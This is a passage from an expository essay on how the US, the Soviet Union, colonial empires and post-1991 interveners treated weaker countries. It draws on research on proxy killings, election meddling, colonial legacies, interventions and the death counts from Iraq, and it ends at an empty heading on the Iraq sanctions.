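American responsibility is clearer in El Salvador, where the army depended on American aid. About 75,000 people died in the civil war of 1980–92. A UN-backed truth commission received more than 22,000 complaints of serious violence, and witnesses attributed about 85 percent of them to soldiers, police, allied paramilitaries or death squads. At El Mozote in December 1981, an American-trained battalion killed close to a thousand villagers, more than half of them children. The next month the Reagan administration certified to Congress that the Salvadoran government was making progress on human rights.

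In December 1983 Vice-President George Bush went to San Salvador and told the army to rein in the death squads. Their killings fell sharply, which suggests that Washington could have reduced them earlier.

El Salvador was part of a wider programme. The historian John Dower, in *Proxy War and Surrogate Terror*, reports that the US Army's School of the Americas trained about 55,000 Latin American officers by the end of the twentieth century. Manuals used there from 1987 to 1991 listed labour unions among hostile groups. The Pentagon later said the objectionable passages were included by mistake, but a former instructor, Major Joseph Blair, said they were central to the teaching.

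Soviet clients killed on a large scale too. Moscow began airlifting weapons to Ethiopia's military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, in 1977, while his supporters were killing tens of thousands of suspected opponents. In Afghanistan, the communist government killed thousands of prisoners before Soviet troops arrived.

| Place | Who did the killing | Estimated deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
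| Western Ukraine, 1944–52 | Soviet forces | About 153,000 | About 2% |
| Hungary, 1956 | Mostly Soviet forces | About 2,500 | 0.03% |
| Afghanistan, from 1978 | Soviet and Afghan government forces, and guerrillas | 0.9–1.25 million | 7–9% |
| Vietnam, to 1975 | American forces and both Vietnamese sides | 1–3.8 million | 3–10% |
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | Army and militias with American support | 0.5–1 million | 0.5–1% |
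| El Salvador, 1980–92 | Mostly army and death squads with American support | About 75,000 | 1.6% |

### Latin America and the Soviet bloc after 1960

The historian John Coatsworth writes that between 1960 and 1990, Latin America had far more political prisoners, torture victims and executed peaceful dissidents than the Soviet bloc did. Dower quotes the passage, and the blog Dead Wild Roses reprints it.

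This is probably right as a count of victims between those dates. Guatemala's civil war alone killed far more people than the roughly 8,000 whom Soviet courts convicted of political speech offences from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. Adjusting for population would make little difference, since about 360 million people lived in Latin America in 1980 and about 375 million in the Soviet Union and its satellites. Chomsky (1991) reports in *Deterring Democracy* that many people in poor countries thought the victims of Soviet rule were in some ways luckier than themselves.

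The start date matters a great deal, however. Coatsworth begins in 1960 because the Soviet government had by then dismantled Stalin's camps. In the early 1950s the camps held about 2.5 million prisoners, and a similar number of people lived in forced exile. A count from 1945 would include these prisoners and exiles, as well as the deportations from the Baltic states and the repression in Hungary after 1956.

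Earlier terror may also have reduced the need for later terror. A Hungarian who knew that Nagy had been executed needed less coercion to keep quiet. Counts of prisoners and executions therefore miss some of the fear that made further arrests and killings unnecessary.

The choice of places also affects the comparison. It leaves out Afghanistan on the Soviet side, and Vietnam and Indonesia, which would add far more deaths to the American side than Latin America does. Cuba was in Latin America but allied with Moscow, and it held thousands of political prisoners in the 1960s. Scholars may also have missed more repression on the communist side. According to *From the Gulag to the Killing Fields*, a collection of accounts of communist repression, there are few thorough studies of repression in communist states other than the Soviet Union.

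Scholars also disagree about how much of the Latin American violence to attribute to Washington. Coatsworth counts at least 24 Latin American governments that the United States helped to overthrow between 1948 and 1990. In 17 of these cases, it encouraged local forces without taking part directly. His total is higher than O'Rourke's count of successful covert operations in the region, largely because he includes cases of encouragement, which is a looser test.

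The historian Stephen Rabe, whose work H-Diplo's *Roundtable XIII 21* (2012) discusses, argues that American presidents of both parties supported anticommunist governments with little concern for the human cost. Hal Brands, also a historian, attributes more of the region's history to Latin Americans themselves, and argues that both superpowers understood local politics poorly and made existing divisions worse. El Salvador suggests that both are partly right, because landowners and officers there had their own reasons to kill but needed American money to keep fighting.

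### Meddling in elections

Superpowers could also influence weaker countries without violence. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, collected cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side win a foreign election. An intervention counted only if it was deliberate and carried a significant cost. Funding a campaign or publicly threatening to cut aid could qualify, but praising a candidate did not.

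Levin found 117 interventions in foreign elections, 81 of them American and 36 Soviet or Russian. About one competitive national election in nine was a target, and nearly two-thirds of the interventions were secret. He estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points, enough to decide many close elections. The United States interfered even in the elections of its best-treated allies, intervening eight times in Italy and five times in Japan.

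Levin found only seven elections in which the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides, even though he looked for a rival's involvement each time he found one power intervening. American officials, however, often said that they intervened because Moscow was doing the same.

These numbers don't show that the United States interfered more overall. Moscow had no need to fund a party in Poland or Bulgaria, where it had already ended competitive elections. Levin's count also excludes coups such as those in Iran and Guatemala, as he told WXXI News (2016). His Soviet evidence rests heavily on notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin smuggled out of Russia, and his American evidence on declassified files and congressional inquiries. Either source could have gaps. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the period to 2014 and has 37 percent more cases in all.

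Voters were not much of a check on this conduct. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports that, in Levin's surveys, Americans and citizens of other intervening countries did not object to their own government meddling in foreign elections.

### Trade and democracy after interventions

*Commercial Imperialism* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the United States profited from the leaders it installed or secretly supported. It identified 51 countries where the CIA successfully did this between 1947 and 1989, and 25 where the KGB did. It then compared each country's trade in years with and without a CIA-backed leader, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year.

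Countries imported about 30 percent more from the United States in years when they had a CIA-backed leader. Their total imports did not change, so American goods replaced goods from elsewhere. Their exports to the United States did not grow. The increase in imports was largest for products that American firms were relatively bad at making, and in countries where the government made up a large share of the economy. Berger and colleagues conclude that client governments bought American goods for political reasons. Increased American aid and loans explain at most 16 percent of the effect.

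The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 percent to more than 60 percent. The effect was much smaller and not statistically significant when measured only from year-to-year changes, though that method was expected to understate it. Even at the higher figure, this was much milder than dismantling factories, but it does mean the United States gained some wealth from its clients while sending them aid.

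*Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) found that American and Soviet interventions to install or support a leader each reduced democracy in the target country by about 33 percent. A later version of this research, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), found effects of similar size, but the Soviet effect was not robustly significant. On this evidence, a leader who depended on Washington was no better for democracy than one who depended on Moscow. The studies provide little evidence about allies whose politics the superpower mostly left alone.

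### Why American conduct varied by region

In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position in Western Europe an "empire by invitation". West European governments asked for American money and then for a military alliance, often before Washington was ready to offer either. Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, did much to organize both. Lundestad argued that American influence grew so far because most West Europeans wanted it, whereas Soviet control in Eastern Europe relied on force. He didn't claim that the Americans acted out of generosity.

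A government can invite a foreign power in without its people's consent. South Vietnam's rulers and El Salvador's army wanted American help. Afghanistan's communist leaders repeatedly asked for Soviet troops in 1979, and when the troops came, they killed the president, who had been one of those asking. Lundestad's idea of an American "empire by invitation" works best where voters could remove the government that had invited the Americans.

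It also leaves open why Washington accepted some invitations on such generous terms. One possible reason is that the United States treated democracies well, as democratic peace theory would suggest. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that Americans ran NATO with habits of bargaining they had learned at home. But a client's regime type in 1945 is a poor guide to how the United States later treated it. Japan and West Germany were defeated dictatorships when American generosity began, and Guatemala and Chile had elected presidents when Washington turned on them. The historian David Schmitz has studied why American governments repeatedly backed right-wing dictators, whose defenders called them a necessary evil.

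Race may be part of the reason Europeans fared better than Vietnamese or Guatemalans, and it probably affected how American soldiers saw Vietnamese villagers. But it cannot explain why the United States went from burning Japanese cities to rebuilding Japan within a few years. Nor does it explain why the United States in 1976 supported Argentina's junta, which killed at least 9,000 people in a country where most people were of European descent.

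The Soviet Union also killed far more people in Afghanistan than in Hungary. The reason may be guerrilla war rather than race. Soviet forces fought guerrillas in both Afghanistan and western Ukraine, while Hungary's revolt was over in days, and they killed a large share of western Ukraine's people too.

American conduct better fits an explanation based on each country's value as an ally. George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing Soviet power, argued in the late 1940s that only a few regions, including Britain, the Rhineland and Japan, had enough industry to fight a major war. The United States wanted these regions' factories and armies on its side, and it could not get willing workers and reliable allies by force. In Guatemala or Indonesia, it mainly wanted to keep communists out of power, and a dictator could do that. Countries with little to offer therefore had less protection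 from mistreatment.

Competition with the Soviet Union made both American aid and American violence more likely. Congress passed the Marshall Plan partly out of fear that hungry European voters would turn communist, and fear of communism also led to the war in Vietnam. Coatsworth's chapter *The Cold War in Central America, 1975–1991* (2010) describes the Soviet Union as generally cautious in poor countries, and American officials as treating the politics of every non-communist government as a possible security problem. But the United States also used force in Central America and the Caribbean when the Soviet Union posed no threat there, occupying Nicaragua for most of the years from 1912 to 1933 and Haiti from 1915 to 1934.

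### Only two superpowers

This comparison includes only one democracy and one autocracy, so any other difference between the two countries could explain why their conduct differed. The United States was much richer, had suffered far less in the war, and had an ocean between itself and its main allies. It could afford to give aid, while the Soviet Union took machinery. Comparing them on more measures of conduct doesn't solve this, because a rich, secure country may do better on several measures at once.

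Vietnam and El Salvador show that a democratic superpower can kill, or pay others to kill, on a scale close to that of its autocratic rival. But the two superpowers did not treat every weaker country alike. The United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's military command in 1966, whereas the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 after Hungary announced it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Regime type may be part of the reason for the difference.

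We can learn more from how each superpower changed than from comparing the two. The Soviet Union deported whole families in 1949, but in 1989 it let Poland form a government led by non-communists and did not send troops. Some of that change came soon after Stalin died in 1953, when the country was still a one-party state, so an autocracy could become much less violent without becoming democratic. It decided to let Eastern Europe go in the same year that Soviet citizens voted in their first competitive national elections since the communists took power. But the country was also running short of money by then, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not want to use force, so it is hard to say how much the elections mattered.

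## Long-run effects of rule by different colonizers

To study the lasting effects of foreign rule, economists and political scientists examine whether one empire's former colonies are now richer, better educated or more democratic than another's. But colonizers did not get their colonies at random. Britain had the strongest navy and could often take the places it wanted most, so if its former colonies do better today, the reason may be conditions that existed before British rule rather than what the British did.

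Any estimate also depends on what would have happened without colonial rule. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Colonial Persistence*, a review of this research, use India as an example. British rule had only a modest effect on India's growth if India would otherwise have grown like China, a harmful one if it would have grown like Thailand, which no European power colonized, and a beneficial one if its earlier trend would have continued. Comparing colonizers avoids guessing how a country would have developed on its own, but researchers still have to separate the effects of each colonizer's rule from those of the places it colonized.

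### Settler mortality

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001), which estimates how much a country's institutions affect its income. Its main measure of institutions is a ten-point index of how safe investments are from seizure by the government. Among 64 former colonies, one extra point was associated with about 70 percent more income per person. But rich countries can afford better institutions, so this correlation does not show which caused which.

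They therefore used an instrumental variable, as Chiba and Gartzke did with fertility. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, which they argued affect today's income only through institutions. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans at very different rates in different places.
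2. Europeans settled where they expected to survive.
3. Settlers demanded secure property and limits on government, as at home. Elsewhere, colonizers set up governments with few limits, mainly to extract wealth.
4. These institutions lasted after independence.
5. Today's institutions affect today's income.

In their data, European soldiers died at a yearly rate of about 78 per 1,000 in Algeria and 2,004 per 1,000 in Nigeria. The rate could exceed 1,000 because new soldiers replaced the dead. They estimate that this difference should leave Nigeria about 2 points lower on the index. Each point multiplies income by about 2.6, so the difference in institutions should make Algeria roughly six times as rich as Nigeria.

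The method fails if the same diseases keep countries poor directly. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that people who grew up with these diseases were mostly immune as adults. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers.

After allowing for settler mortality, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) found that the colonizer's identity mattered little. British colonies scored about 0.6 points higher on the index of protection against expropriation, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and French colonies scored about the same as those of other European powers. British rule had, if anything, a slightly negative net effect on income. They concluded that former British colonies do better mainly because Britain took more places where Europeans could settle.

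### Disputes over the death rates

In a critique also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2008) objected that Acemoglu and colleagues had given 36 of the 64 countries a death rate from another country. For example, they assigned Cameroon, Angola and Uganda a rate from French campaigns in western Mali. For 16 Latin American countries, they relied on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths. For Hong Kong, they used the rate for British troops who fought near Beijing in 1860, although soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at 19 times that rate.

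They also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who caught more diseases because they often lacked clean water and shelter. They used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor, which exaggerates the link they were looking for. After Albouy corrected for these problems, the link was too weak for the method to work reliably.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy had to drop almost 60 percent of the sample to get a different result, and that even then the result depended largely on one unusual country, Gambia. They agreed that some of the highest death rates were too extreme. When they capped every rate at 250 deaths per 1,000, the link became stronger and held even without the figures Albouy rejected.

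The cap limits the effect of extreme death rates, but death rates may still be linked to income in some other way. Assenova and Regele, in *Revisiting the Effect of Colonial Institutions on Comparative Economic Development* (2017), found that hotter regions had higher settler mortality and have lower output today.

Geography can also mislead because neighbouring countries resemble each other, which can make unrelated variables look connected. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that varied gradually across a map. A common statistical test found a significant relationship in 38 percent of cases, when it should have done so in about 5 percent. They also added controls for world region and distance from the equator to the settler-mortality study. If mortality and institutions were unrelated, a result as strong as the one that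 remained would occur about 25 percent of the time. Of 30 well-known studies of history's lasting effects, only two stayed significant at the usual 5 percent level under their full method. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove the others, since the data may be too weak to tell.

Economists still use settler mortality, but more cautiously. *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026), which develops a statistical method for models whose assumptions the data reject, treats it as one of three disputed instruments. The finding that British rule made little difference depends on controlling for settler mortality, and that control may not work if the death rates are wrong.

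### Islands

Small islands offer another test, because the wind affected when Europeans reached them. In *Colonialism and Modern Income*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009) used prevailing winds to predict how long each island had been a European colony. They argued that wind strongly affected sailing ships but has no direct effect on income today.

Islands that had been colonies for longer are richer now. As Fenske and colleagues summarize the result, each extra century of colonial rule raised income per person by roughly 40 to 70 percent. On that estimate, an island colonized for 300 years would be two to three times as rich as a similar one colonized for 100.

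A 2006 draft by Feyrer and Sacerdote found that, on islands, years under British, French or Dutch rule were associated with higher incomes, while years under Spanish or Portuguese rule had no effect. Years before 1700 did less good than later ones. Spain and Portugal started their empires early, so it is hard to tell whether the ruler or the period made the difference. They also found that an island's own history of democratic institutions did not predict its income.

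### The border in Cameroon

Britain and France took Cameroon from Germany in the First World War and divided it between them. In 1961 the southern half of the British part joined the formerly French part to form one country. People on both sides of the old border therefore lived under the same colonizer before the split and have lived under the same government since 1961.

Lee and Schultz (2011), in *Comparing British and French Colonial Legacies*, compared villages on either side of the former British-French border in Cameroon. Villages on the British side were wealthier and had better public services. To explain this, they pointed to Britain's use of local rulers and France's use of forced labour. But British rule through local rulers does not seem to help everywhere. Fenske and colleagues cite research that found worse political development in the former British colonies that relied most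 on local rulers.

The schooling gap in Cameroon closed and later reopened. Dupraz (2019), in *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, found that men born in the decades after the division had about one more year of schooling on the British side. The advantage disappeared for those born after 1950, because France spent more on schools and Cameroon's government later favoured the French-speaking side. It has since returned, and Dupraz attributes this to the French practice of making pupils repeat years, which leads many to drop out. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) cites this research as a warning against treating a gap across any one border as a fixed colonial legacy.

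Both parts of Cameroon were under international supervision, first by the League of Nations and then by the United Nations, so the results may not apply to ordinary colonies. Evidence from other borders suggests causes besides the colonizer's nationality. In Brazil, inequality today is higher on the Portuguese side of the old border with Spain's empire. Researchers cited by Fenske and colleagues attribute this to slavery and earlier economic change there rather than to Portuguese rule itself.

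### Income, schooling and democracy

Former British colonies were more democratic than others just after independence. Alexander Lee and Jack Paine's *British Colonialism and Democracy* (2019) found that this gap shrank over the following decades until little of it remained. Before independence, Britain had usually held elections in its colonies for longer than other colonizers had. But elected governments in Ghana, Uganda and many other poor countries soon gave way to dictators, while several former French, Spanish and Portuguese colonies later became democracies.

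The way a colony became independent may matter more. Fenske and colleagues cite a study which found that countries whose independence movements were led by rural guerrillas, rather than urban protesters, are more likely to be autocracies today. If democratic colonial powers were less likely to fight over independence, as Goldsmith and He found, democracy at home could have left colonies better off in this way.

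Belgium and Portugal had too few colonies for firm conclusions. Belgium's three, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, are among the world's poorest countries, and none has become a stable democracy. Portugal provided even less schooling than Belgium, and about nine in ten adults in Mozambique could not read at independence in 1975. Civil wars in Angola and Mozambique then did great damage. Cape Verde, also a former Portuguese colony, has held free elections since 1991 and is much richer than Mozambique.

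### Japan in Korea and Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910, both until 1945. Its governors in Korea were military men who answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. Taiwan and South Korea are now rich democracies, so a simple comparison with British or French Africa would make the more autocratic colonizer look better.

The political scientist Atul Kohli argued in 1994 that Japan laid the foundations for South Korea's growth. It replaced a weak royal administration with a large, disciplined one, worked closely with big companies, and suppressed workers and peasants. By Kohli's count, the colonial government had about 87,000 officials in 1937, more than half of them Japanese, while France governed a similar number of people in Vietnam with about 3,000 French officials. Park Chung-hee, who took power in 1961 and oversaw the start of South Korea's boom, had been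 an officer under the Japanese. He too directed credit to favoured firms.

Stephan Haggard, David Kang and Chung-in Moon replied in 1997 that the colonial economy was less impressive than Kohli claimed, and that too much changed after 1945 for colonial rule to explain later growth. Japanese managers went home, land reform broke up large estates, and the Korean War destroyed much of the industry. South Korea also grew slowly in the 1950s, although its government had inherited much of the colonial bureaucracy.

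North Korea's history supports these critics. Japan ruled the North too, and the North inherited most of Korea's heavy industry, but it is now far poorer than the South. Kohli could still be right that a strong bureaucracy was necessary for growth, though not sufficient. But Korea had centuries of central government before Japan arrived, and the United States gave South Korea and Taiwan large amounts of aid after Japan left. Either could explain part of what looks like a Japanese legacy.

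### Why regime type is hard to isolate

These studies usually label a colony by its main colonizer, and one label can cover several regimes. A French king's army conquered Algiers in 1830. An emperor, several republics and the Vichy dictatorship ruled Algeria afterwards, but in the data it is simply a French colony.

There were also few colonizers to compare. Of Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal, only Portugal was a dictatorship for most of its last half-century of colonial rule. Even if regime type made no difference, Portugal would have a one-in-four chance of ranking last on any given measure. It was also the poorest of the four, which could explain why it built so few schools.

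Britain and France were both democracies, so the Cameroon studies show that two democracies could leave different legacies, but not whether democratic and autocratic colonizers did. Comparing Portugal's republic of 1910–26 with the dictatorship that followed would not help much either, because schools and courts take decades to build and their effects are hard to assign to one regime.

Whether a colonizer was democratic at home may also have made little difference to how it ruled its colonies. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the historian Patrick Manning, who wrote that Europeans set up absolutist governments in Africa while representative democracy was winning in Europe.

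Britain governed some districts of India directly and left others to local princes under its supervision, which allows a comparison between officials of an elected government and hereditary rulers. Districts formerly under the princes have had better schools, health facilities and roads since independence, according to a 2010 study by the economist Lakshmi Iyer. To account for the possibility that Britain annexed the most promising districts first, Iyer used several states that it took over between 1848 and 1856 after their rulers died without a natural heir. One possible explanation for the result is that Britain removed the worst princes, which gave the others a reason to govern well. If so, the threat of removal did more for these Indians than direct rule by a parliamentary state.

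### A good legacy is not good treatment

Colonizers who treated people badly sometimes left behind useful industry and infrastructure. From 1830 the Dutch forced villagers in Java to grow sugar and other export crops. Fenske and colleagues report that places in Java that had sugar factories under Dutch rule are more industrialized today, partly because the industry brought roads, railways and public services. Elsewhere, forced labour often had the opposite effect. Districts of Peru and Bolivia whose people Spain forced to work in its mines are now poorer than their neighbours.

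Japan also ruled Taiwan and Korea harshly. By its own count, the colonial government executed nearly 12,000 Taiwanese between 1898 and 1902. Official figures put the number of Koreans killed by Japanese forces during the 1919 independence protests at about 550, while a Korean estimate puts it at about 7,500. During the Second World War, Japan sent some 700,000 Koreans to work in its mines and factories, many of them by force.

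Democracies also took a great deal from people who could not vote. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a calculation that taxes took close to 60 percent of Africans' income in the Belgian Congo in the 1920s and 1930s, when Belgium's parliament was in charge of the colony.

Comparisons of present income also leave out people who did not survive colonization. In Australia and the United States, most people who now benefit from the settlers' institutions are not descended from the peoples whom settlers killed or drove off the land. In much of the Caribbean, most of the original inhabitants died after Europeans arrived, and colonizers replaced them with enslaved Africans. Researchers who find that longer colonial rule made an island richer are measuring the income of its present residents.

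## Armed interventions and sanctions since 1991

By the time the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the colonial empires were gone. For roughly the next two decades, no state came close to the United States in its ability to send forces abroad, and most other rich countries were its democratic allies. A weak government that quarrelled with the United States could no longer ask an equal superpower for help. This period is the nearest precedent for a democracy with unmatched power, though an imperfect one, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons and China was growing fast.

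The United States used force more often after the Soviet Union collapsed. The political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted almost 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019. More than a quarter of them took place after the Cold War, in about 12 percent of that time. The count includes small operations such as shows of force, so it is a poor measure of how many people the interventions killed.

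### Five interventions

| Intervention | Stated aim | Authorization | Deaths | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 (NATO) | Stop Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians | None from the UN Security Council | About 500 civilians from NATO bombs, about 10,000 Albanians from Serbian forces | Serbian withdrawal, independence declared in 2008, regular elections |
| Sierra Leone, 2000 (Britain) | Evacuate foreigners, then support the elected government | Invitation from that government | One British soldier and at least 25 militiamen in the main battle | War over by 2002, elected governments since |
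| Afghanistan, 2001–21 (United States and allies) | Destroy al-Qaeda and remove the Taliban | Self-defence, which the Security Council recognized, and later a UN mandate | About 176,000, including 46,000 civilians | Taliban back in power in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2003–11 (United States, Britain and others) | Disarm Iraq and remove Saddam Hussein | No new UN resolution | Disputed: 150,000 to 600,000 violent deaths by mid-2006 | Contested elections, civil war, Islamic State's rise |
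| Libya, 2011 (NATO) | Protect civilians | UN resolution | About 70 civilians from NATO bombs, thousands in the wider war | Rival governments, no national election since 2014 |

Security Council authorization did not lead to better results. Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution on Kosovo, so NATO bombed without one. In 2011 both countries abstained on a resolution that allowed "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. NATO kept bombing until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi seven months later. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that the government had failed to verify the threat to civilians, and that a limited mission to protect them had drifted into regime change.

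In Kosovo, NATO pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet, where they were safer but saw less, and NATO lost nobody in combat. During the 78 days of bombing in 1999, Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of the country. Critics argue that the bombing provoked the expulsions, because international monitors had left and Serbian commanders had nothing more to lose. Defenders reply that Serbian forces had already displaced several hundred thousand people in 1998 and were massing troops before the first bomb fell. Nearly all the refugees went home that summer. Some Albanians then attacked Serbs and Roma, tens of thousands of whom fled while NATO troops were in charge.

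The British intervention in Sierra Leone got the best result at the lowest cost. Rebels there had cut off the hands of thousands of civilians, and in May 2000 they took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. British troops secured the capital and its airport, then trained the government's army. But conditions were unusually good. An elected government had asked for help, the rebels were unpopular, and the UN eventually sent more than 17,000 soldiers.

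### Rwanda

In April 1994 Rwanda's government and its militias began killing the country's Tutsi minority. They murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, and some estimates are closer to 800,000. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, and their commander, Roméo Dallaire, asked for more. Belgium withdrew its troops after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them, and on 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. The United States, which had lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia six months earlier, supported the cut. American officials avoided the word "genocide", which might have put them under pressure to act.

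The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2000 that even a large American force, sent as soon as Washington could have recognized the Rwandan genocide, would have saved only about 125,000 Tutsi, because most of the killing took place in the first weeks. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, thought 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped much of it. If either was right, the United States, then at the height of its power, could have saved a great many people with little sacrifice, and its leaders had little to fear from voters if they did nothing.

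Autocracies did no better. China voted for the cut, and Rwanda's government then held a seat on the Council. But few states besides the United States could have flown thousands of troops to central Africa within weeks.

### Counting deaths in Iraq

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The invasion took three weeks, and the fighting that followed among insurgents, militias and foreign troops killed far more people than the invasion did.

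Researchers measured the deaths in two ways. Iraq Body Count, a British group, collects reports of individual civilian deaths from news media, hospitals and morgues. Its total is a minimum because it omits unreported deaths. By mid-2006 it had counted fewer than 50,000.

Other researchers used surveys. They asked a sample of households who had died, and then scaled the answers up to the whole population. A team led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University interviewed 1,849 households in 47 places in 2006. They estimated that the yearly death rate had risen from 5.5 per 1,000 people before the invasion to 13.3 after it. For 26 million people over about three and a quarter years,

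(13.3 − 5.5) / 1,000 × 26 million × 3.25 ≈ 660,000 excess deaths,

which is close to their published figure of 655,000. They put violent deaths alone at about 601,000.

That figure rests on about 300 violent deaths in the sample, so each one represented about 2,000 deaths in Iraq. Because the violence was concentrated in certain places, a few extra interviews in badly hit streets could have changed the total a great deal. The economist Michael Spagat and colleagues argued that the interviewers had favoured houses near main streets, where bombs and gun battles were more common. Burnham's team denied this. A professional association of pollsters later censured Burnham for refusing to disclose parts of his method.

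Iraq's health ministry and the World Health Organization ran a much larger survey, covering 9,345 households. They estimated about 151,000 violent deaths up to June 2006, with a plausible range of 104,000 to 223,000. Some families may have hidden deaths because the interviewers worked for a government that was a party to the conflict, although the researchers adjusted for under-reporting. The interviewers could not reach some of the most dangerous areas, so the researchers had to estimate deaths there.

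The larger survey is probably closer to the truth. Burnham's estimate implies about 500 violent deaths a day for more than three years, when Iraq Body Count was recording about 40. Reporters and hospitals surely missed many deaths, but they are unlikely to have missed more than nine in ten. The larger survey's figure of 151,000 implies that they missed about two-thirds, and some of that gap is because the survey included combatants and Iraq Body Count did not.

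None of these totals separates deaths by who caused them. According to Iraq Body Count, American-led forces killed 37 percent of the civilians who died in the first two years of the war, mostly during the invasion. Insurgents and sectarian militias killed most of the later victims.

### Does imposed regime change bring democracy?

George W. Bush's administration promised that Iraq would become a democracy and that its neighbours would follow. *Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign state imposed a change of regime. It found that setting up elections and other democratic institutions made a country democratic only where it was already fairly rich, had few deep social divisions, and had some experience of representative government.

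West Germany and Japan met most of these conditions after 1945, although bombing had wrecked their cities. Afghanistan met almost none. Iraq had oil, but it also had a history of violence between Arabs and Kurds and between Sunnis and Shias, and only a brief experience of parliaments under a monarchy.

In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Monten and Downes write that the weak, poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards. A stronger intervener can therefore topple more governments without getting better at producing democracies. Where democracy did follow, it is hard to tell whether the invasion caused it, because those countries had favourable conditions and might have become democracies anyway.

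In *Catastrophic Success* (2023), Downes compiles regime changes around the world over the past two centuries and finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and don't reduce the chance of conflict between the intervener and the target. In an essay excerpted by Bunk as *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes writes that more than 40 percent of the states involved had a civil war within ten years. As with covert operations, unstable countries may be more likely to be targeted, so his statistical comparison is better evidence than this percentage.

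Downes describes several ways this happens. Sometimes civil war is part of removing the old regime. After Romania invaded Hungary in 1919 and overthrew its communist government, the new ruler's forces killed roughly 5,000 people in a "White Terror". In other cases the defeated army falls apart and its soldiers become insurgents. In May 2003 the American official governing Iraq dissolved an army of about 400,000 men, who lost their pay but kept their weapons. A new leader may also face conflicting demands from his foreign backer and his own people, as O'Rourke found for covert operations.

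Interveners that are not democracies also cause this harm. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke use a new dataset and the Congo Wars of the 1990s to show that regime change damages relations between the intervener and its target more often than it improves them. Rwanda and Uganda, neither a democracy, helped install Laurent Kabila in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1997. He expelled their troops the following year, and they invaded again.

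### Russia's wars

Russia is the obvious autocratic comparison, but Boris Yeltsin, who began its first war of this period, had won a competitive election. In December 1994 he sent troops to stop the republic of Chechnya from leaving Russia. Russian artillery and aircraft destroyed much of the capital, Grozny. Estimates of civilian deaths run from about 30,000 to 100,000 in a population of about a million. Russian television showed the destruction, the war was unpopular, and Yeltsin's government made peace in August 1996. Vladimir Putin began a second war in 1999 and became more popular because of it. The Russian human rights group Memorial estimated that up to 25,000 more civilians died or disappeared.

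Russia and an American-led coalition bombed Syria in the same years. Russia intervened in 2015 at the request of the dictator Bashar al-Assad, and the coalition fought Islamic State. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted almost 7,000 civilians killed by Russian forces and about 3,000 by the coalition. Using one source for both avoids some of the problems of comparing death tolls, but the group opposed Assad, which could have affected its counts. Coalition bombing also ruined most of the city of Raqqa in 2017.

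Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. The UN had verified about 15,000 Ukrainian civilian deaths by the end of 2025 and thought the true number was considerably higher, partly because it could not investigate in occupied cities such as Mariupol. Many more civilians died violently in Iraq while American troops were there, though other Iraqis killed most of them. The Security Council approved neither invasion, and both governments justified their wars with false claims.

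Russia and the United States treated the territory they conquered very differently. Russia claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022 and forced many residents to take Russian passports. It also moved children to Russia, which led the International Criminal Court to issue an arrest warrant for Putin. The United States annexed no Iraqi territory. It handed power to an Iraqi government in 2004, and most of its troops left in 2011 after Iraqi politicians refused to protect them from prosecution.

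The United States did not always respect Iraqi wishes, however. In January 2020, after an American strike in Baghdad killed an Iranian general, Iraq's parliament voted to expel the American troops who had since returned. Donald Trump threatened Iraq with severe sanctions, and the troops stayed.

### The sanctions on Iraq

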